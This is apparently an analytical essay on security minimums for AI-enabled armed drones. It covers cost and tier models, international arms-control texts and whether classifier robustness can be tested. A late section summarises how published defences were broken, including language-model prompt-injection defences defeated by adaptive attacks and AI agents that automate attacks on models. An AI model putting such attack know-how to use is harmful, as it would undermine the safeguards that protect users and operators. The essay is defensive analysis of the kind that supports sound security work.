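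Others doubt that governments have to choose between speed and safeguards. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than its language suggests, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the memorandum out. Small Wars Journal also cautions that more speed has historically meant less accountability, and vice versa.

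The Pentagon has already published one set of binding rules meant to speed up its developers. Its September 2026 instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" encourages them to use AI, but a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. As Harper reports, developers must also treat AI-written code as unverified, put it through the same security tests as other code, and record which models and important datasets they used. Officials wrote that this baseline lets teams adopt AI "confidently". The instruction covers software in general and leaves each part of the department to assess the risks of its own uses, so it doesn't set a pass mark for weapons.

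The delay a minimum causes depends largely on what has to be tested again. Suppose the example drone's manufacturer updates only the classifier, every 14 days. The tests for forged commands don't need repeating, because the radio and flight software haven't changed. A computer could run the new classifier on a large set of stored images overnight, delaying each update by one day. Independent testers who design new hostile patterns would need longer, perhaps several weeks. A rule could allow each update to go out after the automated test and require the independent testers to examine only every third or fourth version, but a bad version might then be in use for weeks before they caught it.

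Rules also go out of date more slowly if they specify a result instead of a technique. A requirement to use a particular radio cipher is irrelevant to a drone controlled by cable, but the drone can still be required to obey only its authorised operator, which matters because an intruder could send commands from the ground station.

### The 2026 halt to security certification

Opponents of binding minimums can point to the recent suspension of part of CMMC, the American certification scheme for contractors' data security. CMMC doesn't test weapons, but it is a published, binding minimum with a role for outside examiners. In its first phase, companies mostly assess themselves. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase, which would have required assessments by approved private firms from 10 November 2026.

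Cost was the main reason for suspending the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Department of War's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the programme imposed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). The head of the Small Business Administration said it affected more than 100,000 small businesses and that compliance could cost nearly US$600,000, according to GovConWire. The suspension memo called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry rapidly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026).

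There were also too few assessors. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Even if only a third of those 100,000 small businesses had needed an outside assessment, there would have been more than 50 assessments for every assessor, and each one usually takes a team.

Davies also argued in September that "compliance doesn't equal security," because a certificate records only how things stood on the day of the check. That objection would apply to weapons too. She complained that CMMC ignored the machines on contractors' production lines (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). More than half of those who responded to the department's request for comments supported the pause, she said.

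Katie Arrington, the former Pentagon official who led the creation of CMMC, disagrees. In Defense One's *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), she writes that she built the programme because contractors could previously get by on a promise that they followed basic security practices, and adversaries had noticed this. She would keep the standard but apply it more precisely. Officials decide case by case which information counts as sensitive, so two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face completely different assessments. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, also defends outside checks, though it has an obvious interest in them.

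Industry comments complicate the official explanation. The security company Hive Systems, in *CMMC Pause*, relays a press investigation into the department's internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often mentioned the cost of software licences, specialised systems and paperwork, and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about paying for outside assessments. Much of the cost came from security measures that contracts had already required for years. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise suggests that the department acted partly because businesses were struggling to meet existing standards.

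Under the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), contractors must still comply with SP 800-171 despite the suspension, and the department will enforce it through self-assessments and selected government checks. Contractors therefore still pay for the security itself and save only the cost of the outside assessment.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that Davies promised to publish the review's findings. In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. As of 30 October these were still options.

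A minimum for weapons would need far fewer examinations than one for contractors, because there are far fewer weapon designs than contractors. But the examiners would need rarer skills, such as designing patterns that fool a classifier. A government that set a start date before training enough examiners could easily have to suspend the rule, as the Pentagon did.

### Jammers that learn in the field

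Fixed requirements are hardest to apply to systems that keep changing after delivery. The Strategist's May 2026 article on Australia's military AI policy describes jammers that analyze surrounding radio signals, choose responses to unfamiliar ones, and improve with experience. These jammers can change by the hour, while older ones compare signals with a stored library that is commonly updated every quarter.

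The article argues that NATO forces badly need learning jammers. At an exercise in Estonia in 2025, about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The article argues that such jammers could have detected and disrupted the drones' control links.

It objects to the Australian policy's requirement that the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs "must be traceable", which nearly requires the system to be explainable. Even the developers of leading AI models can't trace an output through billions of parameters. Officials who are personally accountable for a system they can't predict will sensibly refuse to field it. The author would instead hold them responsible for the quality of testing and supervision, much as soldiers answer for whether they acted reasonably. The US Army moved in a similar direction in February, when it replaced detailed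 specifications for electronic warfare with a broad description of what it needs.

The author accepts the traceability rule for AI that helps to kill people, and so isn't arguing against strict rules for armed drones. Most of the complaint also wouldn't apply to the candidate minimum, which requires tests of what a model does but no explanation of why. But every new version would have to be retested. A jammer that changed every hour would need retesting 24 times a day, and this requirement would exclude it if it counted as a weapon.

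One way round this is to put fixed limits around the part that learns. A separate, locked program could cap the jammer's power and block the frequencies that ambulances use, and examiners would try to break those limits instead of retesting the model. Some limit is clearly justified, since the article concedes that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications. The limits would also contain the damage if an enemy sent signals to make the jammer learn the wrong response. No limit this simple could stop an armed drone's classifier from mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle, so the classifier probably shouldn't learn during a mission.

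### Cost

Australia ordered 300 drones at about A$5,000 each. If security added A$1,000 to the price of each drone, the same money would buy only 250. Many strike drones fly once and explode, and commanders expect to lose others to jamming or gunfire. An army might reasonably prefer 50 more drones to better security for the other 250.

This reasoning works for dangers that affect drones one at a time. Suppose half the drones get through enemy jamming, so the army pays A$10,000 for each one that does. A better antenna adds A$3,000 and raises the share to 70 percent. The cost per drone that gets through is then

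8,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ A$11,400

The army would do better to buy more cheap drones, as long as a jammed drone doesn't hurt anyone when it comes down.

A flaw that every drone shares, such as a common radio key, can let an enemy disable or redirect the whole fleet. A simple comparison shows when preventing that is worth the cost. It assumes that separate keys, signed software and the tests to confirm them cost a one-off A$200,000 plus A$100 per drone, and that an enemy who exploits the flaw destroys or captures half the fleet before the army can ground the rest.

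For 1,000 drones, protection costs 200,000 + 1,000 × 100 = A$300,000. A successful attack costs 500 × 5,000 = A$2.5 million. Protection therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an attack, over the fleet's life, by more than

300,000 ÷ 2,500,000 = 12 percentage points

If it lowered the chance from 20 percent to 5 percent, the army would avoid an average loss of A$375,000, A$75,000 more than it spent. The last column of the table also includes two deaths among friendly soldiers or civilians when the enemy redirects the drones, at A$5 million per life.

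| Drones in the fleet | Cost of protection | Drones lost in an attack | Reduction in risk needed | Reduction needed, counting two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A$210,000 | A$250,000 | 84 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | A$300,000 | A$2.5 million | 12 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | A$1.2 million | A$25 million | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |

If only the hardware matters, the cost objection holds for small fleets but not large ones. But when the drones might kill the wrong people, even a small reduction in risk justifies the expense for all three fleets, so a drone's price is a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

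These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the one-off cost were A$900,000, roughly the Small Business Administration's highest figure for CMMC in Australian dollars, the 1,000-drone fleet would need a reduction of 40 points, or 8 counting the deaths. The A$900,000 covers security for a whole company's information and is probably too high for one drone design, but it shows why fixed costs worry small suppliers.

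The averages also understate the danger of shared flaws because they ignore whether losses come all at once. A 20 percent chance of losing 500 drones at once has the same average as losing 100 drones one by one. But an army can replace steady losses as they happen, whereas losing half its drones on the morning of a battle could decide the battle. An enemy also has reason to put much more effort into an attack that could bring down a whole fleet than into one that works on one drone at a time.

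### Tiered requirements

A compromise would be to require a few inexpensive protections on every armed drone and more on those that could do greater harm. CMMC already sets different levels for different contractors, but Arrington's criticism of it is a warning that tiers cause trouble when officials have to use judgement to assign them. A weapon's tier should depend on facts that two people would agree on, just as the EU's civil drone classes use weight limits.

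The tiers in this table are invented, and they use parts of the candidate minimum.

| Tier | Which weapons | Main requirements | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every armed drone | Reject forged commands and unsigned software, and behave as declared when the link fails | Everything |
| 2 | Fleets of more than 500 that run the same software, or stations that control more than ten drones | Also trace training data, meet patch deadlines and pass an outside examination | Everything |
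| 3 | Weapons that select their own targets or carry a large explosive charge | Also meet limits on spoofing and on mistaking civilian vehicles for targets | Test methods and a lower limit, with stricter limits classified |

This would answer part of each objection. Most of the numbers useful to an enemy are in the third tier, where programmes could keep their real limits secret. An army at war could start using a new drone after a few days of first-tier tests and complete the second tier within, say, six months. Small suppliers would face an outside examination only if their drones sold well or one station could control many of them.

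Under the compromise, if one ground station runs twenty of the example drones, they fall in the second tier and are exempt from the tests for hostile patterns. An operator could still approve a strike on a bus because the classifier had misidentified it.

Suppliers may also try to stay below a threshold, for example by dividing a fleet of 1,200 drones into three "models" of 400. The rule could define a fleet as all drones that accept the same signed update. A supplier could then avoid the second tier only by giving each group its own signing key and software, which would make it harder for a single stolen key to compromise all 1,200.

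## International talks and why they have produced no security standard

A tiered minimum standard in Australia or the United States would cover only that country's own weapons. If a neighbouring army's drones accept forged commands, an armed group could still seize one and fly it across the border. Preventing that would require an agreement between states, but the best-known international text on autonomous weapons mentions hacking only in brackets.

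### The 2019 guiding principles

The text comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which affirmed eleven guiding principles in 2019. The members endorsed the principles that November (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2019).

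Principle (f) says that a state developing or acquiring new weapons based on emerging technologies in this area should consider how far the weapons might spread and whether terrorists could acquire them. The state should also consider physical and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing".

If the example drone's manufacturer built a version that picks its own targets, its designers could discuss forged commands, decide that authentication costs too much, and leave it out. They would have followed principle (f), because they considered the matter. The principle also leaves "data spoofing" undefined. The phrase surely covers false satellite signals, but it is less clear whether it covers a patterned sheet on a car roof or poisoned training data.

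*Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Article 36, a British group named after the rule on weapons reviews, objects that principle (f) merely tells states to manage access to their weapons and could apply to any weapon. That is true, but a general rule can still be useful, such as one that weapons must not obey forged commands. The bigger weakness is that principle (f) says only that security should be "considered", which does not require states to adopt any safeguard.

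The group considers principle (g) slightly better, because it makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, testing and deploying any weapon. A state that took it seriously would have to assess the risk of a takeover, but it could still decide how much risk to accept.

### From principles to draft rules

Since 2024 the experts have worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as states comment. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't mention cybersecurity, hacking or spoofing. Every member had accepted the subject in 2019, but it has since dropped out of the draft.

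Several provisions touch on security indirectly. Under one, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This would restrain a model that learns during a flight, but it doesn't rule out changes made by a human intruder. Under another, states should ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself. If the shutdown order has no authentication, an enemy could use it to disable the fleet.

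The draft also calls for testing, including realistic simulations of how the weapon will be used. A realistic simulation would include jamming and false signals, since both occur in battle, but a tester could simulate only rain, dust and moving traffic and still claim to have followed the text.

Later drafts became stricter about performance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes the July 2026 draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It wanted the limit because a civilian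 bus that had carried soldiers might be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon struck it. The ICRC didn't propose any protection against hacking.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report as including a definition, legal prohibitions, human control, accountability and a "broad range of risk mitigation measures". He did not mention cybersecurity, but his summary may have left out a minor clause, so it is weaker evidence than the wording of the December draft.

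Another of principle (f)'s concerns seems to have dropped out. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the group's debate on a revised draft the day before, Armenia regretted that the draft didn't address the transfer of these weapons or their possible diversion to unauthorized recipients.

**The November decision.** The next step was a review conference of all the treaty's members. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty protocol in 2027. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, instead proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

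On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to a looser plan, under which the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

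The experts therefore have two years during which any state could propose a security clause. But the December draft covered only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. If that scope remains, a security clause would not cover the example drone, because an operator approves its strikes.

### Declarations, summits and resolutions

Other efforts cover military AI more broadly. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and Australia but not China or Russia. The declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" of the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life, and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.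 It is not legally binding, and each state decides what counts as appropriate.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each one produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel attended but held back, and the hosts did not invite Russia |
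| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, including the United States | About 30 that attended, including China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China, among others |

The Seoul document comes closest to a security commitment. Its endorsers agreed to discuss measures that include rigorous testing protocols and better cybersecurity, but the agreement sets no requirements that any drone must meet. The A Coruña declaration supports robust testing and encourages states to share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with national security.

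Support for the REAIM documents shrank as they became more detailed, possibly because governments avoid specific commitments. The 2026 figures are weak evidence for this explanation, because Reuters reported that some delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

The UN General Assembly has involved far more states, but its resolutions on these subjects are recommendations. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, made a statement at the informal exchanges that followed on 15–17 June 2026. Løvold reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a separate resolution on autonomous weapons. These votes show wide support among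 governments for international rules, but a state can vote for all of these resolutions without changing how its drones verify commands.

### NATO and AUKUS

Allies have more reason than rivals to set common security rules, because they may fight together and sometimes share a network. The summary of NATO's first AI strategy, published in 2021, warns that adversaries will try to exploit flaws in the allies' AI. It recommends "adequate security certification requirements for AI", including analysis of specific threats and tailored security audits. A revised strategy in 2024 called for an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI.

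Certification requirements of that kind could become a real minimum. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, but NATO isn't known to have published any security pass mark for AI-enabled weapons.

NATO could already set a security standard through a standardisation agreement, or STANAG, in which allies agree to use the same technical standard. Each ally decides whether to ratify the agreement, and may do so with reservations. Many STANAGs are public, but NATO restricts others, especially those on encryption, to member governments and approved suppliers.

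STANAG 4703, on the airworthiness of light military drones, limits the chance of a catastrophic failure in the lightest aircraft to about one in 10,000 per flight hour. Governments with very different drones therefore managed to agree on a public numerical limit. But like the American accident figures in Military Standard 882E, that limit doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

STANAG 4586, also public, specifies how ground stations and drones exchange messages, so that one ally's station can control another's aircraft. This is useful in a coalition, but a break-in at the least secure ally's station could endanger the other allies' drones. As sharing control becomes easier, allies have a greater need for a common rule about who may use it.

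Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further in practice through AUKUS, their security partnership. In late 2023 they ran a trial in South Australia called TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments). Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic ground vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their navigation, to see whether the vehicles could still complete their missions. The three countries can evidently test each other's vehicles under attack. But because the trial was meant to find weaknesses, it didn't need a threshold that a vehicle had to meet, and the countries have not published one.

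### The defence exclusions in European law

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk civil AI systems to resist attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. It exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore require a classifier that helps a company screen job applicants to resist manipulation, but not one that helps a military drone distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle.

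The Act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding military AI. National security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties. Military AI is also subject to international law, which the preamble calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for systems that use lethal force. International law is a reasonable framework for deciding when a weapon may strike, but it has no technical security requirement for these weapons.

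The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap because it excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence. When the Act applies in full in December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell digital products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates. An ordinary laptop that an army buys as a ground station would have to meet these rules, but a drone designed only as a weapon would not.

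### The four tests applied

| Text | Published? | Binding? | Testable? | About AI weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW principle (f) | Yes | No | No | Autonomous weapons only |
| Rolling text of December 2025 | Yes | No, a draft | No | Autonomous weapons only |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | No | No, all military AI |
| REAIM documents | Yes | No | No | No, all military AI |
| General Assembly resolutions | Yes | No | No | Some cover autonomous weapons |
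| NATO AI strategy | In summary | No | No | No, all of the allies' defence AI |
| NATO standardisation agreements | Many | On allies that ratify them | Often | None known on their security |
| EU AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, but not for weapons | Partly | No, both exclude them |

### What the negotiating record explains

The best-documented obstacle is the consensus rule. The CCW has 128 members, and any of them can block a decision. JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a treaty mandate in November. But Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye had told the experts that their work should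 not even be a step towards a binding instrument.

The rule also removes text that most states would accept. An earlier draft had a paragraph telling states to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. In den Bosch deleted it, explaining in September that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

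The need for consensus explains the lack of a binding treaty better than the lack of a security clause. The 2019 meeting also worked by consensus, and it endorsed principle (f), which mentions hacking, so states are willing to mention the subject. They would probably have found it easier to agree on a non-binding sentence about testing weapons against forged commands than on much of what the experts discussed.

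Disputes over definitions are also a well-supported explanation for the lack of a standard. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, names the definition of these weapons and the means of ensuring human control as key areas of disagreement. With a day and a half left in the September 2026 talks, the chair was still keeping the definition out of the general debate because its wording might change. Engineers can hardly write tests until states agree on which weapons a text covers. But a security rule could avoid the hardest part of the dispute by covering every armed drone, whether or not it counts as autonomous.

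Human control has taken up much of the attention, and the chair moved the paragraphs about it into an informal evening session. The UN's disarmament office lists seven side events or workshop series at the year's two sessions, on subjects such as procurement, the laws of war, human control and investors (UNODA, 2026). None of their descriptions mentions cybersecurity. This doesn't prove that attention to these subjects displaced discussion of security.

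The emphasis on human control makes sense in a treaty about the laws of war, where the central question is whether a person remains responsible for an attack. But that control depends on security, because an operator can't cancel a strike once an intruder has taken over the drone.

There is only partial evidence that states were reluctant to reveal weaknesses. The December draft encourages them to exchange practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and "bearing in mind national security considerations" or commercial secrets. States evidently wanted to protect information about how they review weapons, but the text doesn't show that they left out cybersecurity for that reason. A rule that weapons must not act on forged commands would also reveal very little.

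### Verification between states

Arms control treaties often depend on inspection. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. Inspectors can't count security flaws this way, because two drones may look identical even if one rejects forged commands and the other carries them out.

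An inspector could ask for the digital fingerprint of a drone's software and compare it with the fingerprint of a version an independent laboratory had tested. A dishonest owner could program the drone to report the right fingerprint while running other software, so the inspector would have to read the chip directly. Even then, the owner could change the software an hour after the inspector left. An inspector from a rival state who could read the code might also find flaws to attack.

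Some of these problems have partial solutions. A state could deposit the fingerprint of its software with a neutral body and keep the software itself secret. After an incident, it would show the software to independent examiners, who would recalculate the fingerprint. A match would prove that the state hadn't altered that file since the deposit. To confirm that the drone was running that file, the examiners would also need the wreck or trustworthy logs.

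These difficulties are real, but it is an inference that they explain the missing standard. Russia and the United States gave other reasons for opposing a treaty mandate. Verification also matters less for a security standard than for disarmament. A state that secretly keeps banned missiles gains an advantage over states that destroyed theirs, but secretly skipping authentication makes a state's own drones easier to steal. States would therefore have a strong reason to comply without inspectors, though some might still cheat to save money, and a stolen drone could hurt people in another country.

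### Rivals' weaknesses and the risk of escalation

International talks may have produced no security standard because a worldwide standard would also help a state's enemies secure their weapons. Every state wants its own weapons to be secure, but in a war it would like to be able to break into the enemy's.

This explanation remains an inference, because no government is known to have given it as its reason for avoiding an international standard, but related behaviour is well documented. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, partly because its spread would make foreign communications harder to read. The US government also has a published process for deciding whether to report a newly discovered software flaw to the manufacturer or keep it secret for its own operations.

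At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits on military AI but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Security rules fit that description only partly, because they make a state's own weapons harder to misuse and restrict the state mainly by requiring time and money.

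States also share an interest in preventing a war that none of them chose. Suppose an armed group hijacks a state's drone near a tense border and flies it into a barracks on the other side. The neighbouring army recovers wreckage with the owner's serial number on it. The owner says someone hijacked the drone, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Authenticated commands would make the hijacking much harder, and tamper-evident logs could support the owner's account.

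Invented figures show how a government might compare the two interests. Suppose it sees a 2 percent chance of war with a rival next year, and believes that weak radio links would let it capture A$500 million worth of the rival's drones. Its expected gain from those weak links is

0.02 × 500 million = A$10 million

Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a third party hijacks one of the rival's drones and starts a war that costs the government A$50 billion. The expected loss is

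0.001 × 50 billion = A$50 million

On these figures, the government should want its rival to fix the radio links, even though it hopes to exploit them. If the chance of an accidental war were below 0.02 percent, it should prefer that the links stay vulnerable. Nobody has good data on that chance, so officials can reach either conclusion in good faith.

There is a precedent for helping a rival secure its weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, explained the purpose of the locks in a public speech without revealing their design, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. An armed drone is far less dangerous than a nuclear weapon, so the incentive to cooperate is weaker, but drones are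 much more numerous and more likely to be obtained by people who should not have them.

The same approach could work in the drafting that begins in 2027. States could agree that armed drones must reject commands from unauthorised people, and let each government decide how to meet that requirement. They could still jam each other's radios, spoof satellite signals and build decoys, so each could keep most of the methods it expects to use in a war.

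## Whether an AI weapon's resistance to attack can be tested against a threshold

If states agreed that armed drones must reject commands from unauthorised people, a tester with a radio could check whether a drone complies in an afternoon. Nobody has an equally simple way to check that a drone's classifier resists deception. Without meaningful pass marks, a public minimum could only list steps for manufacturers, who could follow them all and still build a weapon that is easy to fool.

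### What testers can already check

The example drone obeys a command only if it carries the right tag. If the tag is 128 bits long, an attacker who guesses has one chance in 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of getting it right. That figure follows from the mathematics, so testers don't need trials to establish it. They send forged commands to find out whether the manufacturer built the check properly and switched it on, and most such mistakes show up within a few attempts. Rarer programming errors can go undetected, though formal verification can rule some of them out. Signed software is similar, because altering any byte of a file invalidates its signature.

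Lost-link behaviour has no mathematical guarantee, but testers can list most of the situations that matter. If a flight has five phases and satellite navigation is either working or jammed, there are ten combinations, and testers can cut the link 30 times in each. An enemy might think of a few more situations, such as jamming the link on and off, and testers can add those.

Resistance to false satellite signals is harder to test. Testers can measure the position error in metres, but they have to search for the worst attack, as Panda did in simulation. This problem is worse for the classifier, because an enemy can paint any pattern and place any object in front of the camera.

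### What 300 successful trials prove

The calculation used for the 300 traced images in clause 4 of the candidate minimum also works for trials of a classifier. If the classifier fails in a share *p* of trials, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Stricter limits need proportionally more trials, about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1 percent and 3 million for one in a million. If the classifier fails once, testers need about 475 trials in total to support the 1 percent limit.

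If every trial used up a drone, 300 trials would consume Australia's entire A$1.5 million order. Testing on stored images is much cheaper, but the trials must still be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 images, but if they all show the same bus from nearly the same angle, they provide little more evidence than one trial. The result also holds only for the conditions that testers sampled, so 300 correct answers on buses filmed in summer are weak evidence about buses covered in snow.

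An enemy deliberately looks for conditions that make a weapon fail. Suppose one in a million possible roof patterns makes the classifier report an armoured vehicle as a bus. Testers who try 300 random patterns have a 0.03 percent chance of finding one. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate such a pattern and paint it on every armoured vehicle in the army. The failure rate in battle could then approach 100 percent, even though the testers calculated their results correctly and reported them honestly.

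### How attackers broke published defences

Researchers spent years trying to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. A typical paper presented a defence, tested it against known attacks and reported good results. Other researchers then broke the defence with an attack designed for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers published many of these failures in batches, with ten in 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. Academics now rarely treat breaking a single defence as a research contribution.

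Many of the original tests had the same flaw. Some defences disrupted the calculation that attackers use to find adversarial examples, for instance by processing the image before classifying it. The usual attack then failed and the defence looked strong, but the adversarial examples still existed. Attackers found them by replacing the disruptive step with an approximation that allowed the calculation to work.

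The language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 failed for a similar reason. One marks trusted text and another repeats the user's request, both to make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a document. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, so a tester could truthfully have reported either rate for the same system.

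Designing such attacks used to require specialists. In early 2025 Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it, and the best broke 11 of 51 real defences. Running the agents cost about 50 cents to four US dollars per defence. Those models are now old. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write new algorithms for attacking language models, better than any published before. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built for testing AI hackers. These results suggest that a month of attacking will reveal more weaknesses each year, although none of them involved a weapon's classifier.

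### How well classifiers resist known attacks

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images, has held up better than most defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 classifiers trained this way, using their published scores against a standard set of four attacks. The classifiers date from 2024 or earlier.

The best result came from a classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. It was right 93.6 percent of the time on ordinary images and 75.3 percent of the time when an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. On ImageNet, a harder collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the average accuracy of 30 classifiers fell from 73 to 47 percent under attack, even though the attacker could shift each pixel by only 4 steps.

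Testers can therefore measure resistance to a known set of attacks, and a regulator could set a pass mark for it. But the measured accuracy is a best case, since a stronger attack can only lower it. An accuracy of 75 percent would also be poor for a weapon.

A strict pass mark could also make a drone more dangerous when nobody is attacking it. Bunzel found that adversarial training on ImageNet reduced accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.5 percentage points, compared with normal classifiers of the same design. A weapon's classifier has fewer categories, so it would probably lose less accuracy. Still, a manufacturer could accept more mistakes about ordinary buses in order to meet a limit on mistakes caused by hostile patterns. Any rule on accuracy under attack therefore needs a separate limit on mistakes in normal conditions.

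### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The most widely used method for large models is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible general guarantee. It works in three steps:

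1. A program makes thousands of copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. The typical size of the noise on each pixel is σ (sigma), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the votes, the program makes a cautious estimate of *p*, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label.

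The answer then can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Roughly, the random noise is so much larger than the attacker's change that it masks the change.

To measure the total change, the program squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Cohen and colleagues explain that within a radius of 1, an attacker can turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each.

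A patterned sheet on a car roof is far outside that limit. Suppose it fills 40 by 40 pixels of the drone's image and changes each by half the brightness range. The total change is

√1,600 × 0.5 = 20

This is about 17 times the certified radius of 1.16. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 copies and the usual 99.9 percent confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2 × σ. A radius of 20 would therefore need a σ above 6. Because the whole range from black to white is only 1, that much noise would leave nothing of the picture.

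Some researchers have designed certificates for patches of limited size, which better match the threat of a painted roof. But no certificate based on changed pixels protects against a decoy, because the camera records an unaltered picture of a wooden rocket launcher. The smoothed classifier could label the picture "rocket launcher" and certify that label.

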